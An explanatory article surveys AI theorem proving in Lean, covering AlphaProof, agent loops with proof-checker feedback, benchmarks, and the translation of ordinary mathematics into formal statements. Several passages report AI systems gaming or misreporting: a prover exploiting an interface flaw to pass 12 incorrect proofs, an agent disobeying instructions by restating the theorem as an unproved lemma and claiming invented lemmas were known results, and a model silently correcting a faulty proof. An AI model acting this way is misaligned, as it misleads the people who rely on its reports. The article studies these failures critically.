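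The search starts at the theorem and follows promising tactics until it reaches a state it has not explored. The network then suggests six tactics for that state, and Lean runs them immediately. AlphaProof discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same state. It also updates its estimates for every state along the path. Each such pass is one simulation. When choosing between tactics, the program picks the one with the highest value of

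```
γ^(d − 1)  +  c · p · √N / (n + 1)
```

Here d is the estimated number of tactics still needed, and γ is 0.99. The first term is 1 when d is 1 and about 0.61 when d is 50. In the second term, N counts how often the search has chosen any tactic at this state, and n counts how often it has chosen this one. This term makes the search return to tactics it has rarely tried, and the factor c sets the term's weight.

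The factor p comes from the network's probability for the tactic, but AlphaProof takes its 200th root, which turns 0.5 into 0.997 and 0.01 into 0.977. This probability therefore hardly affects the search once the network has proposed the tactic. The search depends more on which tactics the network proposes and how many further steps it predicts.

When a tactic has left several goals, AlphaProof replaces the first term with 1 minus that term, which sends the search to the hardest unproved goal. This order helps because time spent on the easier goals would be wasted if the hardest one is impossible. AlphaProof also requests more tactics for states that it visits often. Unlike a chess program, it never has to commit to a move, so it can keep the whole tree and return to any part of it.

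A search like this will also find mistakes in the software that checks its proofs. Kripner and Straka used an interface to Lean that originally did not send the result of each tactic to the kernel, and their prover found 12 incorrect proofs that the interface accepted. AlphaProof avoids this by running every finished proof through the standard Lean program and checking that it uses only Lean's three usual axioms.

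### Training on 80 million problems

Hubert and colleagues first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of code and mathematics. They then trained it on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, each pairing a proof state with the tactic a person used there. This taught it to write valid Lean tactics and to estimate roughly how long a proof would be.

Reinforcement learning needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. A version of Gemini therefore translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language, often in several different ways, which produced about 80 million formal problems. The translation model makes many mistakes, but a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. Suppose the original problem is to show that 2n > n for every positive whole number n, and the translation leaves out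 "positive". The new statement is false because it fails for n = 0, and Lean can check a proof of this. The steps of that proof are valid training examples even though they don't answer the original question.

AlphaProof tries to prove a statement in half of its attempts and to disprove it in the other half. A scheduling program gives priority to new problems and those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. It rarely repeats problems that AlphaProof has mastered, and it drops those that AlphaProof has disproved. The first attempt at a problem is limited to 250 simulations, and the limit rises after failures, up to 16,000. The network trains only on successful proofs and disproofs, mixed with some of the steps from Mathlib so that it does not forget them.

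This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. Translating the problems took about another 100,000 TPU-days. The training also made searches more efficient. The final network solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 simulations per problem, while earlier versions solved fewer even with much longer searches.

AlphaProof's solution to Problem 2 of the 2020 IMO shows how much a single tactic can do. The problem concerns four numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 whose sum is 1, and the task is to prove that

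(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1

The proof that Hubert and colleagues published has two main tactics. The first brings in a library theorem about weighted averages, which implies that aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d². The second calls `nlinarith`, a classical procedure that multiplies known facts and then applies linear arithmetic. AlphaProof supplied the theorem, along with the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a as hints, and `nlinarith` did the remaining algebra.

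Each tactic receives a reward of −1 however much work it does, so the reward favors tactics that do more. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *REAP* while training Reaper-1, a small open system modeled on AlphaProof. As training continued, its proofs had fewer steps, but each step contained more operations and more calls to automatic procedures. Reaper-1 also introduced more intermediate claims, and the researchers think it became better at finding useful ones. Shorter proofs therefore come partly from better planning and partly from moving work from the search into the tactics.

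### Training again on one problem

If a long search fails, AlphaProof can continue training on problems related to the one it has to solve, which Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes variants of the target problem, including simpler cases, generalizations and possible lemmas. For example, if the task were to find all functions with some property, one variant might be to find only the linear ones, and another to find just the value of such a function at 0. The program uses promising variants to generate more, producing hundreds of thousands for each target.

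A copy of AlphaProof then goes through the same training loop on only the target and its variants. Solving the easier ones can teach it methods that help with the target. The variants don't need known solutions, because Lean checks whatever the system finds.

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on miniF2F, 258 past IMO problems and 189 problems from PutnamBench. The IMO set leaves out geometry because Mathlib lacked many of the necessary definitions. In *PutnamBench*, Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024) translated problems from the Putnam competition, North America's leading mathematics contest for undergraduates, into formal languages by hand.

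| Computation per problem | miniF2F | IMO | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Test-time training added about 15 percentage points on the two harder sets compared with the 12-hour search, but it used a thousand times as much computation. Search alone had gained 10 to 12 points when its computation grew 360-fold. If that rate had continued, a thousandfold increase would have added 12 to 14 points without extra training. Longer searches usually bring diminishing returns, so the advantage of test-time training is probably larger than this estimate suggests, but the table does not measure it.

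The results also depend heavily on the subject. With the most computation, AlphaProof solved 76% of the IMO problems in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics.

### The 2024 olympiad

The 2024 IMO tested AlphaProof on previously unseen problems. Experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand as soon as the organizers released them. One of the combinatorics problems was so hard to formalize that they failed to do it on the first day.

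Four of the five problems required contestants to find an answer and prove it. Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each, and AlphaProof tried to disprove them in searches of up to ten minutes. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6.

AlphaProof then proved all three, using two to three days of test-time training for each. Problem 6 was the hardest in the competition, and only five of the 609 contestants solved it. AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem.

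The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave full marks to each solution. With AlphaGeometry2's geometry solution, this brought Google DeepMind's entry to 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Human contestants had only nine hours for all six problems, so the result showed that a program could find proofs at this level, but not that it could compete under the same conditions.

### Writing the whole proof at once

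Other systems use a language model to write a complete proof, which Lean then accepts or rejects. The model has to infer how each tactic changes the proof state without seeing the result, and one mistake in the middle can make the rest of the proof useless. Kripner and Straka note the advantage that any language model can write whole proofs without special search software or training data that records every proof state. Whole-proof systems therefore benefit directly from progress in general language models.

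At first, neither approach had a clear lead. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* compares systems with 7 billion parameters on miniF2F. The best whole-proof model solved 59.2% of the problems with 64 attempts per problem, and the best tactic-by-tactic search system solved 58.5%.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a much larger model from 2025, learned to break theorems into subgoals and to mix formal proof with explanations in ordinary language. It reached 88.9% on miniF2F. But it solved 5.3% of the 189 PutnamBench problems used to test AlphaProof, and AlphaProof solved more than that with two minutes on one chip.

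Goedel-Prover-V2, also from 2025, can repair its proofs. If Lean rejects one, the model reads the error messages and writes a corrected version. *Pythagoras-Prover (2026)* compares this with writing a new proof from the beginning each time. The table shows results on all of PutnamBench:

| System | Attempts per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, no repair | 32 | 43 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, with repair | 32 | 57 |
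| Goedel-Prover-V2, with repair | 184 | 86 |
| Pythagoras-Prover, new proofs | 32 | 48 |
| Pythagoras-Prover, new proofs | 2,048 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 1,024 | 47 |

Repair clearly helps when a system has few attempts, although each repair takes more computation. With enough attempts, a different model that started each one from scratch did slightly better. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which makes heavy use of Lean's feedback, solved 331 PutnamBench problems and 99.6% of miniF2F.

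These results do not show which approach is better, because the systems differ in size, training and computation. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether a small model with a good search would match a large language model given the same computation. The two approaches can also work together. BFS-Prover-V2, which searches tactic by tactic, solved 86.1% of miniF2F on its own and 95.1% when Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the proofs.

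### Small open systems

Few research groups could repeat AlphaProof's training, and Google DeepMind has not released the system's code. Kripner and Straka built NanoProof so that others could study AlphaProof's method. The model has 1 billion parameters and uses a similar search, closely following the original. They trained it from scratch, with 45 hours of reinforcement learning on four AI accelerators, and released the model, data and code.

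NanoProof solved 50.8% of miniF2F with 16 attempts per problem. HyperTree Proof Search had solved 41% with about 90 times as much computation. AlphaProof solved nearly all of the benchmark, but used more than 10,000 times as much computation as NanoProof. So the basic method works with relatively little computation, but a large part of AlphaProof's performance depends on its scale. Kripner and Straka say that NanoProof is not good enough for IMO or Putnam problems.

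Wang and colleagues' Reaper-1 started from a pretrained general language model with 1.7 billion parameters. It solved 79.9% of miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem, but only 21 of 660 PutnamBench problems. Many miniF2F problems are easy enough for an SMT solver, so a high score on it does not mean that a system can handle undergraduate competition mathematics.

### PutnamBench from one solution to all 672

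In July 2024, Tsoukalas (2024) told other Lean users that the methods his team had tested on the newly released PutnamBench solved only one of its 640 Lean problems. The Lean version has since grown to 672 problems, and its best scores have risen quickly.

In December 2025, Aleph Prover solved 637 problems, according to its maker, Logical Intelligence (*Aleph prover*, 2025). The best previous system had solved 462 of 660. By August 2026, Logical Intelligence reported that Aleph Prover had solved all 672. It took an average of about six hours and $74 per problem, and the most expensive proof cost $1,469. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists five systems that had reported perfect scores by the end of September, including one built on the language model DeepSeek V4.

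A perfect score on PutnamBench is not quite the same as solving the original contest problems. In one problem from 2016, contestants had to calculate an integral, but the formal statement that AlphaProof received already included the answer, 3π/8, so the program only had to prove it correct. Many of the problems and their informal solutions are also decades old, so language models have probably seen them during training.

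New contests avoid the second difficulty. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the company's system solved eight of the twelve problems by the end of the December 2025 competition and the other four over the following days. The system's proof of Problem A1 took 110 minutes to find and contains 23 theorems and 561 tactics, while its proof of Problem A3 contains 1,701 tactics.

Since miniF2F and PutnamBench are now too easy to separate the best systems, Lean's developers host a harder benchmark called lean-eval. Most of its problems have known informal solutions that are difficult to turn into formal proofs. People can keep adding problems, and Lean checks the submitted proofs automatically. Axiom Math's prover leads the public ranking with 264 problems solved.

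## General language models that work with a proof checker

AlphaProof learned to write Lean tactics by attempting 80 million formal problems. Several of the strongest newer systems skip this training and use a general language model, such as Claude or Gemini, in a loop with Lean.

The loop starts with a Lean file that contains the theorem's statement and the placeholder `sorry` instead of a proof. Lean accepts `sorry` but marks the theorem as unproved. The model plans an argument and edits the file. A surrounding program then has Lean compile the file, which runs every tactic and checks the result. If a step fails, Lean reports the line, the reason and often the goals that remain. The program passes this report to the model, which revises the file. The process ends when the file compiles without `sorry` or the budget runs out.

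The placeholder also helps with planning, because a model can state three lemmas and have Lean confirm that the theorem follows from them before trying to prove any of the three. Some systems plan in ordinary language first. In *OpenProver* (2026), the model looks for a complete informal proof, translates it into Lean, and returns to the informal version if the translation exposes a flaw.

### A proof that takes two attempts

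*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) includes a full exchange on a small theorem. The theorem is that if a and b are elements of a ring and ab = −ba, then (a + b)² and (a − b)² both equal a² + b². A ring is a system with addition and multiplication in which ab and ba can differ, as they can for matrices.

The model saw at once that ab + ba = 0, so the middle terms of each square cancel. Its first draft tried to leave the algebra to the tactic `ring`. The comments here show what happened:

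```
have hab : a * b + b * a = 0 := by
  rw [h]       -- uses ab = −ba; the goal is now −(ba) + ba = 0
  ring         -- ERROR: no progress
constructor    -- splits the theorem into its two equations
· ring_nf      -- meant to expand (a + b)², but leaves it as it was
  rw [add_comm (a * b) (b * a), hab]  -- ERROR: no ab + ba to replace
```

The other equation failed in the same way. After reading the errors, the model wrote itself a note that `ring` assumes ab = ba, so it would have to expand the squares using named lemmas. The second draft did this:

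```
· rw [sq (a + b), sq a, sq b]
      -- (a + b)(a + b) = aa + bb
  rw [add_mul, mul_add, mul_add]
      -- (aa + ab) + (ba + bb) = aa + bb
  rw [add_assoc, ← add_assoc (a * b), hab, zero_add]
      -- aa + bb = aa + bb
```

This version compiled. A separate call to the model then confirmed that the statement was unchanged and that no `sorry` remained. The mathematical idea was right from the start, and the errors led the model to change only how it had written the idea in Lean. The model searched Mathlib in both rounds, but the results did not include the lemmas it used.

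### What each part of the loop adds

Requena and colleagues call their system a minimal agent. An agent is a language model that can use tools and that a program calls repeatedly. They measured what each part of the system contributes by starting with Claude Opus 4.5 alone, adding one part at a time, and testing each version on 100 random PutnamBench problems.

Without feedback, the model solved only about 5% of the problems in 20 independent attempts at each. Showing it its last attempt and Lean's report produced the largest improvement. It still tended to repeat older mistakes, and adding memory to address this produced the second-largest improvement. With notes like the one about `ring`, the model proved about 7% more theorems at 20% lower cost than with a record of its last five attempts. Tools for searching Mathlib and the web helped less.

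Memory and search helped mostly by preventing wasted attempts. Compared with feedback alone, the full system made 53% fewer errors from using names that don't exist and 26% fewer syntax errors. The number of attempts that ended with unproved goals hardly changed, so more of the model's effort went into the proof itself.

The final version of the minimal agent solved 54.7% of PutnamBench in a single run of up to 50 rounds per problem. Hilbert, a much more elaborate system, solved 55.9% but used up to 1.88 billion tokens per problem, compared with 4.2 million for the minimal agent. The minimal agent cost an average of $12.60 per problem across several benchmarks, including failures. Because it could search the web, where solutions to old Putnam problems are easy to find, its PutnamBench score mainly measures how well it writes Lean.

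*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that not every model benefits from feedback. It compared 128 independent attempts with one attempt followed by up to 20 revisions, using 30 of the easier problems in a new olympiad benchmark. Revision raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 20.0% to 36.6% but lowered the score of Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained specifically for Lean, from 10.0% to 6.6%. Kung and colleagues think that reading error messages and keeping track of a long exchange can matter as much as skill at writing a proof in one go. Without feedback, a correct informal proof did not raise Gemini's score above 20.0%, so its main difficulty was again writing valid Lean.

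### AlphaProof Nexus and open problems

The same kind of loop can prove theorems nobody has proved before. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system tested on two collections of open problems.

The first set consists of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. An online catalogue lists more than 1,200, and volunteers had written Lean statements for 353 of them by February 2026. AlphaProof Nexus attempted all 353 and solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per solved problem. The second set comes from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Gemini chose 500 conjectures that looked interesting, approachable and not too famous, and translated them into Lean. AlphaProof Nexus attempted 492 of these and proved 44 that people then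 confirmed were correctly translated and previously unproved.

One of the solved Erdős problems, from 1970, is to find an infinite set of whole numbers in which no member divides the sum of two larger members. The set must also be dense enough that, for large N, it has at least some fixed fraction of √N members up to N.

The agent built the set from widely spaced blocks and gave each block its own odd prime. Every number in a block is a multiple of the block's prime, and every number in a later block leaves remainder 1 when divided by that prime. If a is in one block, b and c are larger, and at least one of them is in a later block, then b + c leaves remainder 1 or 2 when divided by the prime of a's block. Since a is a multiple of that prime, a cannot divide b + c. If all three are in the same block, they lie between some number P and 1.1P, so b + c is more than 2a but at most 2.2a and is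 not a multiple of a.

The agent also had to make the blocks large enough to meet the density condition, but the idea is short. After Google DeepMind published the proof, people noticed that a small change to a construction in the 1970 paper would also have worked, so the problem's age did not mean it was very hard.

The system also helped mathematicians with their own questions. In optimization, it proved a faster rate of convergence for a known algorithm. The researchers had let the agent change the algorithm's step-size schedule, so it searched for a schedule and a proof together. In algebraic geometry, it settled a question that had been open for about 15 years.

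Tsoukalas and colleagues examined a sample of failed attempts and found that the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. It kept doing this even when told not to. It also left some lemmas unproved, claiming they were known results when it had made them up. Lean did not accept either kind of attempt as a finished proof, because each still contained `sorry`.

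The cost of a few hundred dollars per problem does not include the 344 failures. If each failure had cost as much as a success, the cost per proof would be about 39 times higher. The real figure could be higher still, because a failed search runs until it reaches its limit.

### Four versions of the agent

Tsoukalas and colleagues built four agents, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the proofs:

- The basic agent runs several copies of the loop that share nothing. When a session ends without a proof, the model leaves notes in the file for the next one.
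- The second agent can also send unproved goals to AlphaProof.
- The third has no access to AlphaProof, but its copies share a pool of partial proofs. Lean cannot tell which incomplete proof is most promising, so a cheaper model ranks them in groups of seven. The program turns the rankings into ratings like those of chess players and usually continues from a highly rated proof.
- The full agent has both AlphaProof and the shared pool.

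The full agent found the nine Erdős proofs. Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran the other three agents on the same problems, and the basic agent also solved all nine. The full agent was two to five times cheaper than the basic agent on two of the hardest problems, but cost about twice as much on the rest. They had chosen the full agent because simpler loops did poorly on competition problems when they planned the project, but language models had since improved.

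The researchers chose these nine problems because the full agent had already solved them. The comparison therefore does not show how many of the 353 problems the basic agent would have solved, which could be more or fewer than nine.

The choice of model made a much clearer difference. With either of two smaller Gemini models, the basic agent solved none of the nine, even with 100 attempts per problem. AlphaProof's search alone also solved none. Kung and colleagues later proved all nine with Gemini 3.1 Pro in a different program, LEAP, which does not use AlphaProof or any other specialized prover.

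### Programs that organize longer proofs

LEAP stores each lemma once, so different attempts at a theorem can share it. When Kung and colleagues removed this sharing, LEAP's score on the harder half of their olympiad benchmark fell from 56.7% to 40.0%.

LEAP also uses a language model to judge whether a proposed set of lemmas makes the problem easier. Without this reviewer, LEAP failed eight times on a 2025 Putnam problem that it had otherwise solved within two attempts. In one failure, it unfolded the definitions in a goal, folded them back, and tried to prove the original goal again. Lean accepted this step because the goal does follow from itself.

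*MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) divides the work among three kinds of agent. The first writes a plan that lists the lemmas in the order they are needed. The second proves them in Lean, one at a time. The third only answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a lemma is true, whether it needs splitting, and whether the finished Lean code still proves the statements in the plan. If a check fails, the first agent revises the plan.

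The plan for proving a theorem of Burnside's about permutation groups grew from 6 statements to 32. The Lean agent once produced code that compiled but proved a weaker lemma than the plan required, and a checking agent caught this. Another check found a lemma that was false because it lacked a hypothesis.

MerLean-Prover uses Claude Opus 4.7 without extra training. It solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition and 10 of 23 theorems in FormalQualBench, a benchmark based on doctoral qualifying exams. One of the ten took 40 minutes longer than the four-hour limit. The solved theorems cost $118.35 each on average, with a range of $10 to $274. Some of the other 13, including the Green–Tao theorem on evenly spaced primes, are far beyond the level of a normal exam.

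The best earlier open-source system solved eight of the 23, and the general coding agents Claude Code and Codex solved between three and five. Li and colleagues conclude that the surrounding program is a central factor. But they took the other scores from a public leaderboard instead of rerunning those systems with the same model, so part of the difference may come from using different models.

The researchers tested their own program with smaller models on four of the theorems. Claude Sonnet proved all four, usually at lower cost but more slowly. Claude Haiku proved only the two easiest. One of these took four and a half hours and cost $26, compared with 16 minutes and $14 for Opus, because Haiku broke the proof into more steps.

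### What happens without the checker

None of these comparisons separates the effect of Lean's feedback from the effect of being able to revise, because a model that gets one attempt has neither and every version of AlphaProof Nexus has both. To separate them, a test would have to let the model keep revising without feedback from Lean.

Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *AutoformBench*, ran this test. Their benchmark has 341 tasks from advanced textbooks and courses. Experts wrote the Lean statements, and the model has to supply the proofs, often after building definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacks. The models normally have two ways to get feedback from Lean: they can test a piece of code or compile the whole project. Arnal and colleagues removed these tools on 72 of the tasks, but still let the models read files, edit their work and search Mathlib:

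| Feedback from Lean | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Both tools (three runs) | 36–38 | 43–44 |
| Compiling the project only | 36 | 45 |
| Testing pieces of code only | 24 | 39 |
| Neither | 1 | 4 |

The models could solve most of the problems with either tool alone, but almost none without at least one of them. Being able to revise therefore helped little without Lean's reports.

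When models received feedback, the choice of model affected scores more than the program around it. Nine models ran the same simple loop on all 341 tasks, with a limit of $200 per task, and scored between 150 (Claude Opus 4.8) and 281 (GPT-6 Astra). Moving Claude Opus 5 from this loop to Claude Code, a more developed program, raised its score only from 211 to 218. The surrounding program may matter more on harder problems, as it did for AlphaProof Nexus and LEAP.

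The theorems in this test were already known, and Lean graded the final answers, so one wrong lemma name was enough to make a correct argument fail. The results show that these models need Lean's feedback to write valid Lean, but not whether the feedback also helps them find new arguments. To test that, researchers would have to give the same model the same open problems without Lean and have mathematicians judge its informal proofs. Tsoukalas and colleagues credit their basic agent's success to both better models and Lean's feedback, but they did not run the agent without the feedback.

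## Translating ordinary mathematics into formal language

In most of these tests, people had written the formal statements, and the models only had to supply the proofs. Most mathematics, however, exists only in ordinary prose. Autoformalization means using AI to translate that prose into a formal language. Hales describes a form of it in which an AI system reads a paper and outputs a formal proof.

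Formalizing a theorem requires translating both its statement and its proof. If the formal statement is already right, an AI system can attempt the proof any number of times, because Lean's kernel rejects every attempt that fails to prove that statement. Nothing certifies the translation of the statement itself, because Lean cannot check it against the author's intended meaning. A formal statement has statement fidelity if it means the same thing as the informal one.

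### From 20 work-years to 11 days

The Kepler conjecture concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres in three dimensions. Hales puts the effort of formalizing its proof by hand at about 20 work-years. In 2026, AI agents began to finish much larger projects in days or weeks:

| Project | Announced | Time | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture, by hand | 2014 | 20 work-years | 500,000 |
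| Large part of a topology textbook | January 2026 | 2 weeks | 130,000 |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions | March 2026 | 2 weeks | 200,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | September 2026 | 11 days | 13 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups | October 2026 | 24 days | 43.1 million |

*130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) used a very simple setup that connected ChatGPT to Megalodon, a little-known proof checker. Whenever the model stopped, a script sent it the same short prompt, an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 times in all. The subscription cost about $100.

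Maryna Viazovska solved the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions and later, with collaborators, in 24. In 2024, she and Sidharth Hariharan started a project to formalize the eight-dimensional proof. According to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*, the team had written a detailed plan and translated part of the proof when Gauss, an AI system from the start-up Math, Inc., completed the rest in five days. For 24 dimensions, the company gave Gauss only the published paper. Not everyone welcomed the speed. Hariharan told Scientific American, in *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*, that his team had set aside part of the project for a student's thesis.

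Line counts are a poor measure of how much mathematics a project covers. Math, Inc. (2026) used Gauss to shorten its own code from 500,000 lines to about 200,000. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) uses 85,472 lines to cover all 39 sections of the textbook that Urban had partly translated. Even so, projects are covering more mathematics. Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose published proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and in November 2026 it released a translation of the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

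### How a large project is organized

Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because its agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform designed for such projects (Chen, Lu and colleagues, *Prove2Me*, 2026). It stores the statement of each theorem separately from its proofs. An agent that can't prove a theorem directly can reduce it to several lemmas, which any other agent can then try to prove. Published statements never change, so many agents can work in parallel, and Lean doesn't have to recheck everything that depends on a lemma when the lemma gets a new proof.

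In the Fermat project, dozens of Claude agents built a network of 29,511 theorems this way. They followed a known proof, so the new part was the formalization, unlike in AI work on the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people only wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities. Before an agent worked on a lemma, other agents usually checked whether it was true as written, which caught several false lemmas early.

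People only need to read the goal and the definitions it depends on, although Prove2Me also has them approve the main milestones. They don't have to check whether the lemmas match the mathematics they came from, because a false lemma can't be proved, and a true but badly translated one either still helps prove the goal or is useless. The goal is easy to check for Fermat's Last Theorem because its statement only involves powers of whole numbers. Anthropic reports that a comparison program also confirmed that this statement matches the version already in Mathlib.

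To formalize the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which started from a blueprint of the published proof. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the translation exposed many small problems in the literature, such as misprints and missing hypotheses, and 34 more serious ones. The most substantial was in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes using a different route around the problem.

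### Statements that only look right

Even a very short statement can go wrong. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Apart from the order of the variables, it amounts to this:

```
∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean, the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3 is false unless it also requires a, b and c to be nonzero. Lean's natural numbers, written `ℕ`, include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the false version as a well-formed statement.

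If a translation mistake makes a true statement false, trying to prove the false version would reveal the mistake, because a false statement has no proof. But a mistranslation can also be true. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen point out in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that a system could translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" as "there are infinitely many prime numbers", and then prove the translation.

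They also show how Lean's conventions can hide a problem in the original text. Suppose an author defines n as the smallest whole number for which x + y = n has no solution in whole numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and notes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so a direct translation gives n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the proof.

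Longer definitions leave more room for error. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its formal statement has to include that list. The list includes 26 exceptional groups, called the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib does not yet define. Buzzard estimates that the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which come from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the sporadic groups.

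Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence that no faulty definition left a real simple group off the list, since the theorem would then be false and could not have a proof. But a definition that was too broad could go undetected, because adding extra groups to the list would leave the theorem true. Independent definitions could help. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the sporadic groups and proves their sizes and that they are simple, so people could try to prove that these are the same groups as Tau Ceti's.

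The classification is not an extreme case. Buzzard notes that a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, not counting any proof.

Sometimes the formal statement is correct but belongs to a different theorem. OpenAI published Lean code for 290 of the mathematical results it released in October 2026. Buzzard found that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers, but a reader could easily take "comes with a Lean proof" to mean that the main theorem had been formally proved.

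### When the formal proof is a different proof

Even if the statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the written one. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1, and asked for a Lean version. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model corrected the error without saying so and returned a valid Lean proof. Someone who only learned that the translation compiled could wrongly conclude that the original proof was sound.

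They found similar mismatches in a much more important proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It published a paper and a Lean formalization. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using the first m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs the first m + 5.

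The difference comes from how the two proofs add up an infinite series. Both split F into waves and divide each wave by a number that may be very small. With m + 4 derivatives, the terms shrink roughly like 1/k³, where k is the wave's frequency, fast enough for the sum to be finite. The Lean proof makes them shrink like 1/k⁴, which requires one more derivative.

The paper and the Lean proof also differ in their bound on the effect of pressure and in how they prove it. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the difference between two flows, while the Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place. The paper cites a standard theorem to prove its bound, but the Lean argument needs only a simpler case of that theorem.

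The theorem is still proved. Bastounis and colleagues accept this and do not claim to have found a mistake in OpenAI's paper. The extra derivative does not invalidate the overall argument, because F has derivatives of every order. The mismatch matters to people who want to use the paper's lemmas or learn its methods, because the Lean code guarantees the final result but not the paper's explanation, which still needs ordinary peer review.

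Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that faithful translation is harder than the halting problem. Their argument uses texts like the one about r, where a definition makes sense only if some number exists, and no algorithm can always decide whether it does. This is a worst-case limit, like Church's and Turing's theorem, and it applies to human translators as well. A cautious translator could ask the author to prove that the number exists. We can infer little from this limit about how often AI mistranslates ordinary papers.

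### How often translated statements are wrong

People also make mistakes when translating mathematics into formal language. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 problems in the widely used miniF2F benchmark that cannot be proved as written, because of errors such as missing brackets or the wrong Mathlib function. Other formal statements were easier than the original problems.

Early results for AI were much worse. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two AI judges both gave it at least 9 out of 10:

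| Tools available to GPT-5.2 | Compiled | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 45 |
| Feedback from Lean | 203 | 127 |
| Feedback, library search and a drafting model | 198 | 131 |

Feedback from Lean nearly tripled the number of faithful translations, but it also raised the number that compiled but that the judges rejected from 9 to 76. A model that revises a statement until Lean accepts it can end up with one that means something different from the original. Human reviewers examined the 67 rejected translations from the version with all the tools, and a majority of the reviewers confirmed that 54 were errors.

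In one of these errors, the original statement is that a function has a logarithm exactly when it is never zero and meets a condition about loops. The model's version of the loop condition holds for every function, so the translation effectively drops it. The resulting statement is false, because the function g(z) = z is never zero on the complex plane with the point 0 removed but has no logarithm there.

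Newer models do far better on the same statements. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had one attempt each and no tools, and more than 94% of their translations compiled. GPT-5.2, the judge, rejected 54 of their translations, but other models reviewed these more closely and classified only four as real errors. The true number could be higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen them in training.

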